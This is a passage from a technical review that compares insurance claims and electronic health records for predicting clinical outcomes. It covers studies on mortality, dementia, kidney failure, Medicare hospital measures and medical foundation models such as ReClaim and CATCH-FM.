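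The narrower test is still useful, although the objection is right about the limits of the conclusion. Because both versions used the same kinds of variables, the comparison mostly reflects how much care each source covers and how completely it records diagnoses and drugs. That puts an outpatient EHR at a disadvantage. The result is most relevant to organisations whose existing risk software accepts only diagnoses and drugs. They may not get the same accuracy if they replace claims with codes from their EHRs.

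### Adding claims to an EHR

In *Do functional status and Medicare claims data improve the predictive accuracy*, Deardorff, Jing and colleagues (2022) added claims to an EHR model. They studied 62,014 veterans aged 75 or over who used Veterans Affairs primary care clinics in 2014. Many also received care elsewhere through Medicare that the Veterans Affairs EHR did not include.

The researchers also tested the value of knowing how well a patient functions in daily life. Staff at the 49 medical centres in the study asked patients whether they needed help with five basic activities, such as bathing and dressing, and seven more complex ones, such as shopping and managing money. Claims and most EHRs lack this information.

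The EHR supplied 854 possible predictors, including diagnoses, drugs, laboratory results and vital signs. Every version of the model used exactly 100, so none had an advantage from its size. The researchers followed the patients for up to about six years, during which 48.8% died. The AUCs below come from the 12,402 patients set aside for testing.

| Data in the model | AUC for death |
|---|---|
| EHR | 0.804 |
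| EHR and daily function | 0.809 |
| EHR and Medicare claims | 0.811 |
| EHR, daily function and Medicare claims | 0.814 |

All four versions were well calibrated. Figures from Deardorff and colleagues imply that the fullest model moved a net of about 80 patients in every 10,000 to the correct side of a 50% predicted risk of death. The researchers judged the gains probably too small to matter in clinical practice.

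The small benefit from claims is surprising because the claims included a lot of care from outside Veterans Affairs. Among the patients used to build the model, 4.9% had a hospital stay in the Veterans Affairs data for the previous year, while 10.8% had one in the Medicare data. Adding Medicare's diagnosis codes raised the share of patients identified as having heart failure from 8.9% to 12.2%.

One explanation is that the EHR model used 23 laboratory values and seven vital sign measures, so a patient in poor health could get a high score even if an outside hospital stay was missing. A model built mainly on diagnosis codes would have less other evidence to make up for the missing stay.

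Incomplete Medicare data may also have hidden some of the benefit. Only about 40% of patients had linked Medicare data, and the models appear to have counted the rest as having no Medicare visits. Some of those patients could have been in private Medicare plans, whose claims were not in the files.

Kar and colleagues found a much larger effect of missing care data, but they compared two different groups of patients. Deardorff and colleagues found a smaller difference when they compared models with and without data on outside care for the same patients. This suggests that some of the larger effect in the Kar study came from differences between its two patient groups.

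### Undiagnosed dementia

Roughly half of people with dementia have no diagnosis. Barnes, Benjamin and Boscardin (2026), in *Development and validation of machine learning models to predict risk*, adapted eRADAR, an EHR score for finding these people, to work with claims as well. The score uses two years of data to predict who will get a first dementia diagnosis in the third year, on the assumption that people diagnosed that year already had dementia when it began.

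The researchers first tested the score on more than 8 million Medicare records from 2010 to 2021, some from the same people in different years. The original EHR weights gave an AUC of 0.770. Recalculating the weights for claims raised the AUC to 0.795, and adding new predictors raised it to 0.801. If an insurer had offered memory tests to the 15% of members with the highest scores from the best model, it could have reached 54% of the members with undiagnosed dementia.

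The same-patient comparison used 29,983 primary care patients who had both EHR data and claims. A dementia diagnosis in either source counted as the outcome, so the outcome definition did not favor either source.

| Weights used | EHR | Claims | Either source |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the Medicare claims model | 0.746 | 0.763 | 0.765 |
| Recalculated for each source | 0.766 | 0.773 | 0.777 |
| Recalculated, with more predictors available | 0.767 | 0.776 | 0.778 |

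With weights from the claims model, the EHR was 0.017 behind claims. Recalculating the weights reduced the difference to 0.007, so more than half of the EHR's apparent disadvantage came from using a model built for claims.

The comparison did little to test the value of the clinical detail in EHRs. The data included height, weight and blood pressure, but the researchers describe no laboratory results or cognitive test scores, and they chose not to use free text. A doctor's note that a patient has started getting lost on familiar roads could be more useful than any of the variables they tested.

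The AUCs may also be slightly too high for all three versions. The paper describes testing the Medicare models on a later year's data, but it doesn't mention separate test data for the models recalculated in the smaller group. The researchers also excluded anyone who died during the three years, which a clinic using the score can't do because it doesn't know who will survive.

Barnes and Benjamin co-founded a company whose parent company has developed commercial versions of the score. Boscardin, who had no such interest, supervised the analyses and independently compared the two data sources.

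### Kidney failure

Li and Padman (2025), in *Enhancing end-stage renal disease outcome prediction*, compared how well claims, clinical data and the two combined predicted which people with chronic kidney disease would later develop kidney failure. The clinical data came from a community kidney practice and the claims from an insurer. The models used two years of data, starting when a patient reached stage 3 of the disease. Patients who developed kidney failure did so an average of 4.8 years after reaching stage 3.

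The researchers tried eight types of model on the same 1,422 patients. The four below show how much the choice of model affected the comparison. XGBoost combines many small decision trees. The recurrent neural network and the LSTM, a more elaborate version of it, process a patient's history in order, in three-month steps.

| Model | Claims only | Clinical data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
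| XGBoost | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| LSTM | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Clinical data gave better predictions than claims with logistic regression and XGBoost, but worse ones with the two neural networks. If only one type of model had been tested, either source could have appeared better, depending on the model. Combining the sources didn't always help. The recurrent neural network had a lower AUC with the combined data than with claims alone.

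Claims probably did well partly because diagnosis codes record the stage of kidney disease. The stage depends mainly on eGFR, so the codes contain a rough version of the most important clinical measurement. A model can use changes in the codes over time to detect worsening disease.

The sample is too small to support firm conclusions. Only 86 of the 1,422 patients developed kidney failure, and the researchers used only some of those 86 to test the models. Even with all 86, an AUC of 0.92 would have a margin of error of about ±0.04, so the LSTM's improvement from 0.92 to 0.93 could easily be due to chance.

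Requiring complete data from both sources also changed who was in the study. Initially, 5,518 patients had enough claims data and 6,842 had enough clinical data, but only 1,422 remained after the researchers combined the sources. These patients may have had steadier care than the others. Li and Padman also added artificial cases of kidney failure to the training data because real ones were rare. This can help a model recognise kidney failure, but it tends to make the predicted risks too high unless the developer corrects them afterwards.

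### Medicare's hybrid hospital measures

Medicare now combines claims with EHR data to compare hospitals. For each hospital, it counts the patients who die or are readmitted within 30 days, and uses a risk model to predict how many would be expected given how ill the patients were. Without the risk model, a hospital that admits sicker patients would look worse than it is.

Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 heart failure patients with identical diagnosis codes. At the first, many patients arrive with dangerously low oxygen, and 10% die. At the second, patients arrive in better condition, and 6% die. A model based on claims would predict that 8% of patients die at both hospitals, so the first would look poor and the second good. A model that also used vital signs might predict 10% and 6%, which would match the death rate at each hospital.

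CMS's *Supporting Statement* says the hybrid measures combine claims with vital signs, laboratory results and patient-matching details from hospitals' EHRs. The readmission measure uses six vital signs and seven laboratory results, according to CMS's *2028 Results Reporting Key Dates and Resources*. The mortality measure uses four vital signs and six laboratory results.

CMS delayed requiring hospitals to submit the clinical data. Its original rules made submission mandatory from the 2026 payment year, with the first data due on 1 October 2024 (CMS, *FY 2026 Hybrid HWR and Hybrid HWM Measure Data*, 2024). In the summer of 2024, CMS (2024) proposed to make that round voluntary and to calculate the published results without the clinical data. The next round, which covered care from July 2024 to June 2025, was also voluntary (CMS, *HQR System Now Accepting Hybrid HWR and Hybrid HWM Measure Data*).

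Submission is now mandatory. According to CMS, hospitals had until 1 October 2026 to send data on patients discharged between July 2025 and June 2026, which will affect their payments in the 2028 fiscal year. The next round is due in October 2027. In July 2026, CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) announced changes to several other hospital measures but listed none for these two.

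The requirements allow a lot of missing data. CMS's *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program* (2026) explains that hospitals must submit the clinical data and matching details for at least 70% of discharges. Up to two vital signs and two laboratory results can be missing, so a hospital can meet the mortality requirement with only two of the four vital signs. A hospital that doesn't meet the requirements loses a quarter of its annual payment increase.

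If Zeltzer and colleagues' results apply here, the clinical data should improve the mortality measure more than the readmission measure. The size of the improvement will also depend on which data are missing. For example, a hospital that often lacks these data for its sickest patients could still look worse than it is.

### How a small gain in AUC can change who is flagged

The AUC counts every pair of patients equally, including pairs in which neither patient could be flagged. A hospital that can offer extra help to 10% of its patients cares mainly about which patients are near that cut-off.

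Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients will die within a year, and the hospital flags the 100 with the highest scores. With the old model, 50 of those flagged will die. A new model moves 10 more of the patients who will die into the flagged group, in place of 10 survivors, by raising each of them past 50 survivors in the ranking. The PPV rises from 50% to 60%, but the AUC rises by less than 0.006, because the new model corrects the order of only 500 of the 90,000 pairs of one patient who dies and one who survives.

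The AUC can also rise without changing which patients the hospital flags. If the new model had moved 10 patients who will die from near the bottom of the ranking to the middle, each past 500 survivors, the AUC would have risen by about 0.056, but none of the 10 would have ranked high enough to be flagged.

Zeltzer and colleagues' results show that this matters in practice. They calculated the PPV among the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk. The abstract compares the combined data with claims alone and lists the PPVs in that order, but it appears to list the AUCs in reverse. On that reading, the higher PPV in each pair is for the combined data.

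| Outcome | Gain in AUC from EHR data | PPV, claims only | PPV, both sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.053 | 14.0% | 24.3% |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.051 | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.013 | 35.7% | 37.2% |
| Death within a year | 0.010 | 57.6% | 64.6% |

The AUC rose five times as much for long stays as for death within a year, but the PPV rose only half as much. Zeltzer and colleagues conclude that claims are equally effective for long-term predictions, which seems too strong for death within a year. If a hospital used the predictions to decide which patients should discuss their wishes for end-of-life care, the combined data would correctly identify seven more patients in every 100 flagged. Whether that justifies the expense of linking the data depends on how much those conversations help and what the hospital would otherwise do with the money.

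### Does clinical detail help most in the near term?

A common rule of thumb from these tests is that EHR detail helps most with acute outcomes in the near future. The table orders the AUCs by prediction horizon. A dash means the study did not report that version. The dementia figures use recalculated weights, and the kidney failure figures are for the LSTM.

| Outcome | Horizon | Study | Claims only | EHR only | Both |
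|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Current stay | Zeltzer and colleagues | 0.897 | – | 0.950 |
| Stay of seven days or more | Current stay | Zeltzer and colleagues | 0.786 | – | 0.837 |
| Readmission | 30 days | Zeltzer and colleagues | 0.698 | – | 0.711 |
| Death | One year | Zeltzer and colleagues | 0.902 | – | 0.912 |
| First dementia diagnosis | Following year | Barnes and colleagues | 0.773 | 0.766 | 0.777 |
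| Death | Up to about six years | Deardorff and colleagues | – | 0.804 | 0.811 |
| Kidney failure | Several years | Li and Padman | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The two largest gains from adding EHR data are in predicting outcomes of the current hospital stay, which fits the rule. The best evidence for the rule is the comparison between predicting death in hospital and death within a year, because the patients and the event are the same and only the time horizon differs. The dialysis study also supports the rule, since vital signs mattered most for predicting near-term deaths.

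Readmission fits the rule less well, since EHR data improved the AUC by only 0.013 despite the short 30-day horizon. Hospitals usually discharge patients once their vital signs have settled, so those measurements may no longer distinguish the patients who will return. Readmission also depends on whether someone can get to a follow-up appointment or has help at home, which neither source records reliably. It would be more accurate to say that EHR detail helps most when the outcome depends on the patient's physical state at the time of the prediction. Such outcomes usually occur soon after the prediction, but some early outcomes depend more on other factors.

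The evidence that clinical detail adds little to predictions over longer periods is weaker than the table suggests. The dementia study had no laboratory results or notes, the kidney study had too few cases, and the veterans' study measured what claims add to an EHR, not what an EHR adds to claims. In the remaining comparison, which predicted death within a year, the AUC barely changed but the PPV rose by seven percentage points.

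## Large models pretrained on claims and on health records

Researchers built each model in those tests for one outcome. A foundation model first learns general patterns from a very large number of patient histories, and developers then adapt it to many outcomes. The approach suits claims because insurers hold them for so many people. A large enough claims model might also make up for the test results and measurements that claims lack.

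ReClaim, a model from Yale and other universities, is the main test of this idea in this report. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models to Unlock Real-World Evidence from Nationwide Medical Claims*, drew on 43.8 billion events from more than 200 million people in MarketScan between 2008 and 2022. They excluded some people, including those without drug coverage or with less than 180 days of enrolment, and trained the model on the remaining 118 million.

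### Turning a history into tokens

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a model of patient histories, the tokens stand for events such as a diagnosis or a dispensed drug. ReClaim's vocabulary has 20,861 tokens. The raw codes would have needed more than 180,000, so Ma and colleagues translated ICD-9 diagnosis codes into ICD-10, split each diagnosis into a broad disease and its details, and replaced each drug product with its active ingredient.

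Each sequence starts with the person's sex and year of birth, followed by the start of coverage, the type of plan and the state. The events come next, grouped by month and by type of claim. Other tokens count the months between events and mark each new year, so the model's input records long periods without events. A final token marks the end of coverage.

The middle column below shows roughly what MarketScan would record of Mrs Dunn's spring if it included her claims. The right-hand column lists what an EHR sequence could add.

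| | Claims tokens | Possible extra EHR tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March, clinic and laboratory | Outpatient; heart failure and its subtype; type 2 diabetes; HbA1c test; metabolic panel; office visit; about $100 | HbA1c in the highest tenth of results; creatinine, weight and blood pressure, each in its own band |
| March, pharmacy | Pharmacy; furosemide; about $5 | Order for furosemide |
| Gap | One month passes | Exact dates and times |
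| April, pharmacy | Pharmacy; furosemide; about $5 | – |
| April, hospital | Inpatient; acute on chronic heart failure as the main diagnosis; type 2 diabetes; stay under seven days; about $10,000 | Oxygen saturation in the lowest tenth; BNP in the highest; drugs given on the ward |

The cost token is the month's total for that type of claim, rounded to one significant digit. If the two blood tests add $18 to the $130 allowed for Mrs Dunn's visit, the total of $148 becomes $100.

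This format discards some of the information in claims. The furosemide token has no dose or days' supply, so the model can't calculate the proportion of days covered. Within a month, pharmacy claims always come before hospital claims, so a drug that Mrs Dunn collected after her discharge in April would appear before her admission. Two hospital stays in one month would merge, so the format is poorly suited to predicting 30-day readmission. Ma and colleagues chose monthly grouping because it worked best for predicting disease. In trials with their smallest model, the mean AUC was 0.616 with monthly grouping, 0.603 with weekly and 0.597 with daily.

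EHR models must turn measurements into tokens. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted the results of each test at a Toronto children's hospital into ten equal groups (*Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*). One token can then represent both the test and the group, such as "glucose, highest tenth", or the model can receive "glucose" and "highest tenth" as separate tokens.

Grouping results into tenths also loses detail. If the highest tenth of HbA1c results starts at 8.5%, Mrs Dunn's 8.9% gets the same token as a result of 11%. The model can distinguish her from a patient at 6.8%, which a claims model can't do, but not from a patient at 11%, whose diabetes is much worse.

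### Learning to predict the next event

During pretraining, the model processes each history in order and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Suppose it has processed Mrs Dunn's March visit and the start of a pharmacy claim, and it assigns furosemide a probability of 30%. If the next token is furosemide, the loss at that position is −ln(0.30), or 1.20. If the model had assigned furosemide 60%, the loss would have been 0.51. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average loss over billions of positions.

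Pretraining requires no manual labels, because the model is trained to predict the next event in each patient's history, which is already in the data. To predict it well, the model has to learn which drugs follow which diagnoses and how diseases tend to progress. A claims model also learns billing habits, because it is trained to predict what a provider will bill next.

Developers can get a risk estimate from a pretrained model in several ways. One is to simulate each patient's future many times. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* with Comet, Epic's family of models trained on its customers' EHR data. Comet generates each future one event at a time. If 9 of 60 simulated futures include a heart attack within two years, the predicted risk is 15%. With 60 simulations, the estimate moves in steps of about 1.7 percentage points,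 which is coarse for a disease that fewer than 1.5% of people develop. The researchers found that predictions of new diseases were especially sensitive to the number of simulations.

Ma and colleagues instead added a second stage, called post-training. They took 100,000 of the training histories, inserted an instruction token at a random point in each, and deleted everything after that point except diagnoses that were new to the patient. The model learned to predict future diagnoses when given the instruction. It can then score every disease in a single step, without simulation.

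Fine-tuning is a more specialised method. The developer adds an output layer for one outcome and continues training on patients whose outcome is known.

### ReClaim's disease predictions

Ma and colleagues tested ReClaim on a million people excluded from training. For each disease, they took people who developed it and cut off their histories at least a year before the first diagnosis. They compared these people with others of the same sex and ten-year age band who never had the diagnosis. Matching on age and sex removes two of the easiest predictors, so the resulting AUCs will tend to be lower than those from studies that compare people of all ages.

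The table gives the mean AUC across diseases. LightGBM is a decision-tree method similar to XGBoost. Delphi is a transformer (the type of neural network used in language models) designed for disease histories.

| Test data | Diseases | ReClaim | Delphi | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, 2008–2022 | 1,208 | 0.756 | 0.694 | 0.663 |
| Claims, diagnoses from 2023 onward | 1,131 | 0.679 | 0.630 | 0.504 |
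| Stanford EHR data | 1,024 | 0.726 | 0.690 | 0.647 |
| Yale New Haven EHR data | 1,149 | 0.697 | 0.677 | 0.638 |

In the first test, ReClaim beat Delphi for 92% of diseases and LightGBM for 80%. Its lead was largest for rare diseases, at 0.071 over Delphi and 0.169 over LightGBM. This is plausible because a model trained on one rare disease has few cases to learn from, while a foundation model can use patterns from related conditions.

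Accuracy varied with the type of disease. The mean AUC was 0.820 for mental disorders and 0.774 for circulatory diseases, but about 0.725 for diseases of the eye, ear and digestive system. The mean AUC also fell with age, from 0.776 for people in their fifties to 0.663 for those in their nineties.

How long before diagnosis the history ended made a larger difference. The mean AUC was 0.810 when it ended a month before diagnosis, 0.773 at six months, 0.756 at a year and 0.611 at five years. A month before diagnosis, many patients have probably started seeing specialists and having tests, which appear in their claims. An insurer would struggle to match the one-month figure, because some of those recent claims would not have arrived yet. The average record covered only 45 months, so the five-year figure comes only from people with much longer coverage than most.

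### How the other models were trained

ReClaim's developers also trained the models they compared it with, so the comparison depends on how they trained them. They retrained Delphi on the same claims but, following Delphi's public code, gave it only demographic data and diagnoses. ReClaim also had procedures, drugs, costs and plan details. The LightGBM models, one for each disease, used data from 5 million people. Their inputs were demographics and counts of each code, without the order or timing of events.

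ReClaim's lead over Delphi could therefore come from its richer inputs, its larger size or its post-training. The paper's other results suggest that post-training contributed most. Before post-training, the largest version of ReClaim, with 1.7 billion parameters, had a mean AUC of 0.618, lower than Delphi's and LightGBM's. Post-training raised the AUC by 0.138 and improved predictions for 97.9% of diseases. Increasing the model's size from 140 million to 1.7 billion parameters had raised it by 0.013.

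Some of the gain from post-training may come from the format of the test. The scoring method relies on the instruction token, so if the researchers also used it for the earlier version, they tested that version with a token it was never trained on. Delphi had no comparable second stage, so the experiment doesn't show how well a smaller model would do with post-training.

LightGBM's mean AUC of 0.504 on the later data is no better than guessing, and Ma and colleagues don't explain why. The cause is more likely to be something specific to this test, such as a difference in how much history the code counts covered, than changes in coding or medical care since 2022. The LightGBM disease models still had AUCs of about 0.64 on EHR data, which differ from their training data in many more ways, and a separate LightGBM model for costs explained more of the variation on the later data than on the earlier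 data.

ReClaim's lead of 0.175 over LightGBM on the later data is therefore weak evidence that pretraining protects a model against change over time. Its lead of 0.049 over Delphi is more believable. ReClaim's mean AUC was also 0.077 lower on the later data than in the first test, although the two tests covered slightly different sets of diseases.

### Forecasting costs

Predicting costs is a natural task for a claims model, because most EHRs don't contain what insurers paid. ReClaim simulated 20 versions of each person's following year without any post-training, and the researchers used the cost tokens to estimate total spending. The LightGBM model used demographics, diagnoses, drugs and, where available, the previous year's total cost.

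| | LightGBM, 2008–2022 | ReClaim, 2008–2022 | LightGBM, 2023 onward | ReClaim, 2023 onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in cost explained | 28% | 37% | 34% | 45% |
| Average error | $5,871 | $4,982 | $7,881 | $7,293 |
| PPV for people predicted to cost over $30,000 | 56% | 64% | 63% | 67% |
| Share of people costing over $30,000 identified | 34% | 36% | 38% | 46% |

The cost results are better evidence for pretraining than the disease results, since ReClaim beat LightGBM without being trained specifically to forecast annual costs. The gain is useful for budgeting, but even the best version missed more than half of the people who went on to cost over $30,000. ReClaim predicted pharmacy costs better than hospital costs, probably because people refill the same drugs regularly, while many admissions are sudden. Using even these better forecasts to judge who needs care would carry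 the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found when health systems treat cost as a measure of need.

### A claims model on EHR data

The Stanford test used data from 5,845 people and the Yale test used data from 113,590. The researchers converted these EHRs into the claims format and marked the costs as missing. ReClaim's mean AUC was 0.028 lower at Stanford and 0.059 lower at Yale than on claims for the same diseases. It still had the highest average of the three models, although LightGBM matched or beat it for about four in ten diseases at Yale.

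Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop. First, hospitals see sicker patients, so diseases were more common in the EHR data. The typical disease was 2.95 times as common at Stanford as in MarketScan, and 1.49 times as common at Yale. Second, EHRs code, capture and date events differently from claims.

Differences in prevalence can't fully explain the drops in AUC, because Stanford had the larger difference but the smaller drop. The Stanford prevalence ratio is also inflated. One case among 5,845 people is already a prevalence of 171 per million, so any rarer disease that appears in the data will look too common. A change in prevalence alone mainly affects calibration rather than AUC, which Ma and colleagues used to judge the disease predictions.

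The second explanation is more convincing, particularly because EHRs miss care from other health systems. But the tests don't measure the value of clinical detail, because ReClaim has no tokens for laboratory results or vital signs. Converting the EHRs to the claims format would have dropped any HbA1c values they contained.

### When a larger model stops helping

*A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues, 2026) tested model size more directly. It used claims from 2.3 million patients of 32 hospitals to train five models with between 2.2 million and 101 million parameters. The inputs were diagnoses, drugs, age and sex. In pretraining, the models learned to fill in the 15% of tokens hidden from each history, using the events both before and after each gap.

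The pretraining loss fell with every increase in model size, but the predictions did not always improve. After fine-tuning on 100 to 1,000 patients, the two largest models were best at predicting new diagnoses of high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease. For new prescriptions of amlodipine (for blood pressure) and pregabalin (for nerve pain), the best model had only 11 million parameters. Pretraining it took 54 hours, compared with 232 hours for the largest model.

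Aratake and colleagues suggest that prescribing follows guidelines, so there is less for a large model to learn. This explanation is reasonable, but two drugs and two diseases are too few to establish a general rule. The researchers also removed every code that occurred fewer than 10,000 times, which left 936 diagnoses and 994 drugs. A larger model might have learned more if the rarer codes had been kept.

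For each outcome, the best of the five models beat LightGBM on the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises PPV across different levels of sensitivity. This comparison favours pretraining, because LightGBM was trained on at most 1,000 patients and was compared with whichever of the five models did best. The data also didn't reliably link a patient's care across hospitals, as claims usually do.

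### Epic's models

Comet, which some later papers call Curiosity, is the closest EHR counterpart to ReClaim. Waxler and colleagues trained it on 115 billion events from 118 million patients in Epic's Cosmos database, which pools records from 310 health systems. The largest version has 1 billion parameters. Its inputs are demographics, visits and the reasons for them, diagnoses, drugs, procedures, and laboratory results grouped into ranges. It does not use vital signs or clinical notes, so even this model uses only part of what an EHR holds.

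The researchers compared Comet with models they had trained separately for each of 78 tasks. Comet had no task-specific training, yet it matched or beat the specialised models on most tasks. For readmission within 30 days, the largest version had an AUC of 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best specialised model. It also did better on four of five tasks that involved a sudden worsening of a chronic disease, such as an asthma attack.

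Comet's results were weaker on other tasks. Among patients changing their treatment for high cholesterol, the specialised models were better at predicting every diagnosis tested, including heart attack and stroke. For first diagnoses in the general population, Comet had the higher AUC for only one of six diseases, but the higher AUPRC for all six. Comet improved with size on nearly every task, and most of the gains had not levelled off.

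Laboratory results also widened the range of outcomes that Comet could predict. One task was to predict whether patients starting a new diabetes drug would have an HbA1c below 7% two to four months later. A developer with only claims couldn't train a model to do this because the HbA1c results needed as labels would be missing.

Comet's AUCs can't be compared with ReClaim's, since the patients, outcomes and comparison groups all differ. The main results also don't include a version of Comet without laboratory results, so they don't show how much the laboratory results contributed.

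### Cancer prediction in Taiwan

CATCH-FM is a claims model, although *Intercept Cancer* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an EHR foundation model. Its training data came from Taiwan's National Health Insurance Research Database, which consists of registration records and the claims that providers submit for payment. The data are unusually complete because one public insurer covers more than 99% of the population.

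CATCH-FM, a model with up to 2.4 billion parameters, was pretrained on data from about 3.2 million people and fine-tuned to predict pancreatic, liver and lung cancer a year ahead. Pretraining raised the share of pancreatic cancers identified by a 160-million-parameter version from 55.7% to 70.7%, at nearly the same specificity.

The table compares the largest version with LightGBM. The last column covers only patients with no earlier cancer.

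| Cancer | Sensitivity, LightGBM | Sensitivity, CATCH-FM | AUPRC, LightGBM | AUPRC, CATCH-FM | CATCH-FM sensitivity, first cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic | 51.3% | 73.7% | 0.729 | 0.825 | 57.6% |
| Liver | 52.3% | 69.0% | 0.731 | 0.769 | 51.7% |
| Lung | 47.0% | 63.3% | 0.689 | 0.696 | 45.5% |

The gap in sensitivity exaggerates CATCH-FM's advantage over LightGBM, because CATCH-FM also flagged about twice as many people without cancer. Specificity was 99.1% to 99.3% for CATCH-FM and 99.6% to 99.7% for LightGBM. The AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a single cut-off, shows a clear gain for CATCH-FM in pancreatic cancer and almost none in lung cancer.

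The comparison group made the task easier for every model. Just over half of the patients with cancer had already had a different cancer, while nobody in the comparison group had any cancer code. An earlier cancer code was therefore enough to identify a patient as a case. The lower sensitivity for first cancers is a better guide to how CATCH-FM might work in screening. About 3% to 4% of the people in the test had the cancer in question, far more than in the general population. Most flags in the general population would be false alarms.

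Even for first cancers, whether CATCH-FM outperformed simpler models depended on the training data. When the training data included patients with earlier cancers, XGBoost had a higher AUPRC than CATCH-FM for liver cancer (0.652 against 0.514) and lung cancer (0.618 against 0.414). CATCH-FM performed much better than XGBoost for all three cancers when the training data included only first cancers.

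Sun and colleagues also tested CATCH-FM on pancreatic cancer in Stanford's EHR data, after fine-tuning it on 1 to 128 local patients with the disease and an equal number without it. They compared it with CLMBR, a model pretrained on the EHRs of 2.57 million Stanford patients. CATCH-FM had the higher AUPRC at every sample size and the higher AUC up to 64 cases, even though the researchers had to match 62% of the codes by the similarity of their descriptions.

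The test shows that pretraining on claims from another country can be as useful as pretraining on local EHRs. It doesn't show that a patient's claims are as informative as her EHR, because both models made their predictions from the same Stanford EHRs. CATCH-FM also had 17 times as many parameters as CLMBR. A version of CATCH-FM close to CLMBR's size still had the higher AUPRC but a lower AUC.

### Can scale make up for missing detail?

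A larger model can make better use of claims, but it can't detect a difference between patients that the claims don't reflect. In the earlier example of 100 patients with diabetes, 80 have a 5% risk of a heart attack, and 20 have a high HbA1c and a 15% risk. If their claims differ in ways that a simple model misses, that model's AUC within the group is still 0.50.

Suppose a larger model detects a pattern of frequent repeat tests and drug changes in 15 of the 20 patients with high HbA1c and 8 of the other 80. It would give those 23 patients a risk of about 11.5% and the other 77 a risk of about 5.6%. Its AUC would be 0.58, compared with 0.62 for a model that had the HbA1c values. In this example the larger claims model closes about two-thirds of the gap, but adding parameters won't help with the five high-risk patients whose claims look ordinary.

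Consistent with this, ReClaim did best on chronic diseases that generate repeated claims, and Ma and colleagues report weaker results where diagnosis depends more on scans, tissue samples or sudden symptoms. ReClaim outperformed Delphi and LightGBM, which shows that it uses claims better than they do. All three models lacked laboratory values, so the comparison doesn't measure what those values would have added.

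An experiment by Guo and colleagues gives some indirect evidence on that question. They trained versions of the same EHR model with and without the values attached to each event, then tested them on 74 prediction tasks involving hospitalized children. Adding the values raised the mean AUC by only 0.009 when each token combined a test with its result, and didn't help when the test and result were separate tokens.

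This result is only weak evidence that a claims model loses little by lacking test results, because the version without values still had the detailed record of tests and treatments that a hospital EHR contains and a claim for an inpatient stay mostly doesn't. Agniel and colleagues showed that the choice and timing of tests can themselves be highly informative. Most of the children also had short histories, and an average over 74 tasks can hide a large gain on a few of them.

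Guo and colleagues suggest that the separate tokens failed because their model had too little data to learn, for example, that a high result means something different for glucose than for creatinine. A larger model trained on more data might learn such differences. Scale would then help EHR models make better use of clinical detail, and the gap between claims and EHR models could grow as both get larger.

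None of these five studies trained two large models of the same design on data from the same people, one using claims and the other using EHRs with laboratory results and vital signs. Such a test should cover deaths in hospital as well as new diagnoses, because smaller models predicted those deaths clearly better with EHR data. ReClaim's disease tests mostly involved predicting diagnoses a year or more ahead.

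## Using a model on new patients, sites and data sources

ReClaim was less accurate on EHR data from Stanford and Yale than on claims similar to its training data. Risk models often lose accuracy on unfamiliar data, and the remedy depends on how the new data differ from the training data.

### What can differ between two settings

New patients may differ from those the model was trained on. For example, a model trained on an insurer's working-age members might have to score a hospital's 85-year-olds. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, an imaging study, calls this population shift, and uses prevalence shift to mean that an outcome is more or less common for reasons unrelated to patient demographics.

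The same patient can also be recorded differently in claims and in an EHR. A claims model run on Mrs Dunn's EHR might count her furosemide order as a dispensed drug even if she never picked it up. An EHR model run on her claims would have no creatinine or weight. Any model moved between claims and EHR data has this problem, even if it scores the same people.

Data sources can also record outcomes differently. *CardioMeta* (2026) trained a model on a US health survey and ran it on MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database, to predict diabetes, high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease. The model's accuracy fell sharply on the hospital data, where patients were older and sicker and labels came from clinical documentation instead of standardised survey measurements. A little extra training on the hospital's data improved the results substantially.

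### What a shared vocabulary can fix

Many research databases use the OMOP Common Data Model, which puts data from different sources into the same tables and codes. Paracetamol, for example, can have one code in US data and hundreds of billing codes in Taiwanese claims (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*). Without a common code, a model trained in one country would not recognise the drug in the other.

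But converting data to OMOP can't remove differences in how and why the codes were recorded. A heart failure diagnosis from a bill, an outdated problem list or an order for an ultrasound can end up as the same OMOP code. John, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction*, note that incomplete data and different coding practices remain after conversion.

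*When Validation Fails* (2025) tested whether a model that predicted blood pressure in one intensive care database would work in another, using only inputs that both databases defined in the same way. The model explained 21% of the variation in blood pressure in the database it was built on, but in the other it did worse than predicting the average for everyone. The model was weak even in the original database, so a stronger one might have performed better in the second.

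### Correcting for prevalence

A difference in prevalence is the easiest to correct. Suppose a claims model comes from a population in which 2% of people have the outcome, and a hospital wants to use it on patients of whom 6% do. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the odds are 0.0204 in the claims population and 0.0638 at the hospital, or 3.13 times as high. To correct a prediction of 10%, the hospital converts it to odds of 0.111 and multiplies by 3.13. The result is 0.348, which corresponds to a probability of 0.348 / 1.348, or about 26%.

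The correction raises every prediction but leaves the AUC unchanged. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen, 2025) shows that the correction applies Bayes' rule. It assumes that the model's inputs have the same distribution in both places among patients who have the outcome, and also among those who don't.

This assumption fails when the new data are recorded differently. Suppose the model's only input is whether a patient had a hospital stay in the past year. Each column below describes 10,000 people. In the last column, the hospital's EHR is missing half of the stays because they took place elsewhere.

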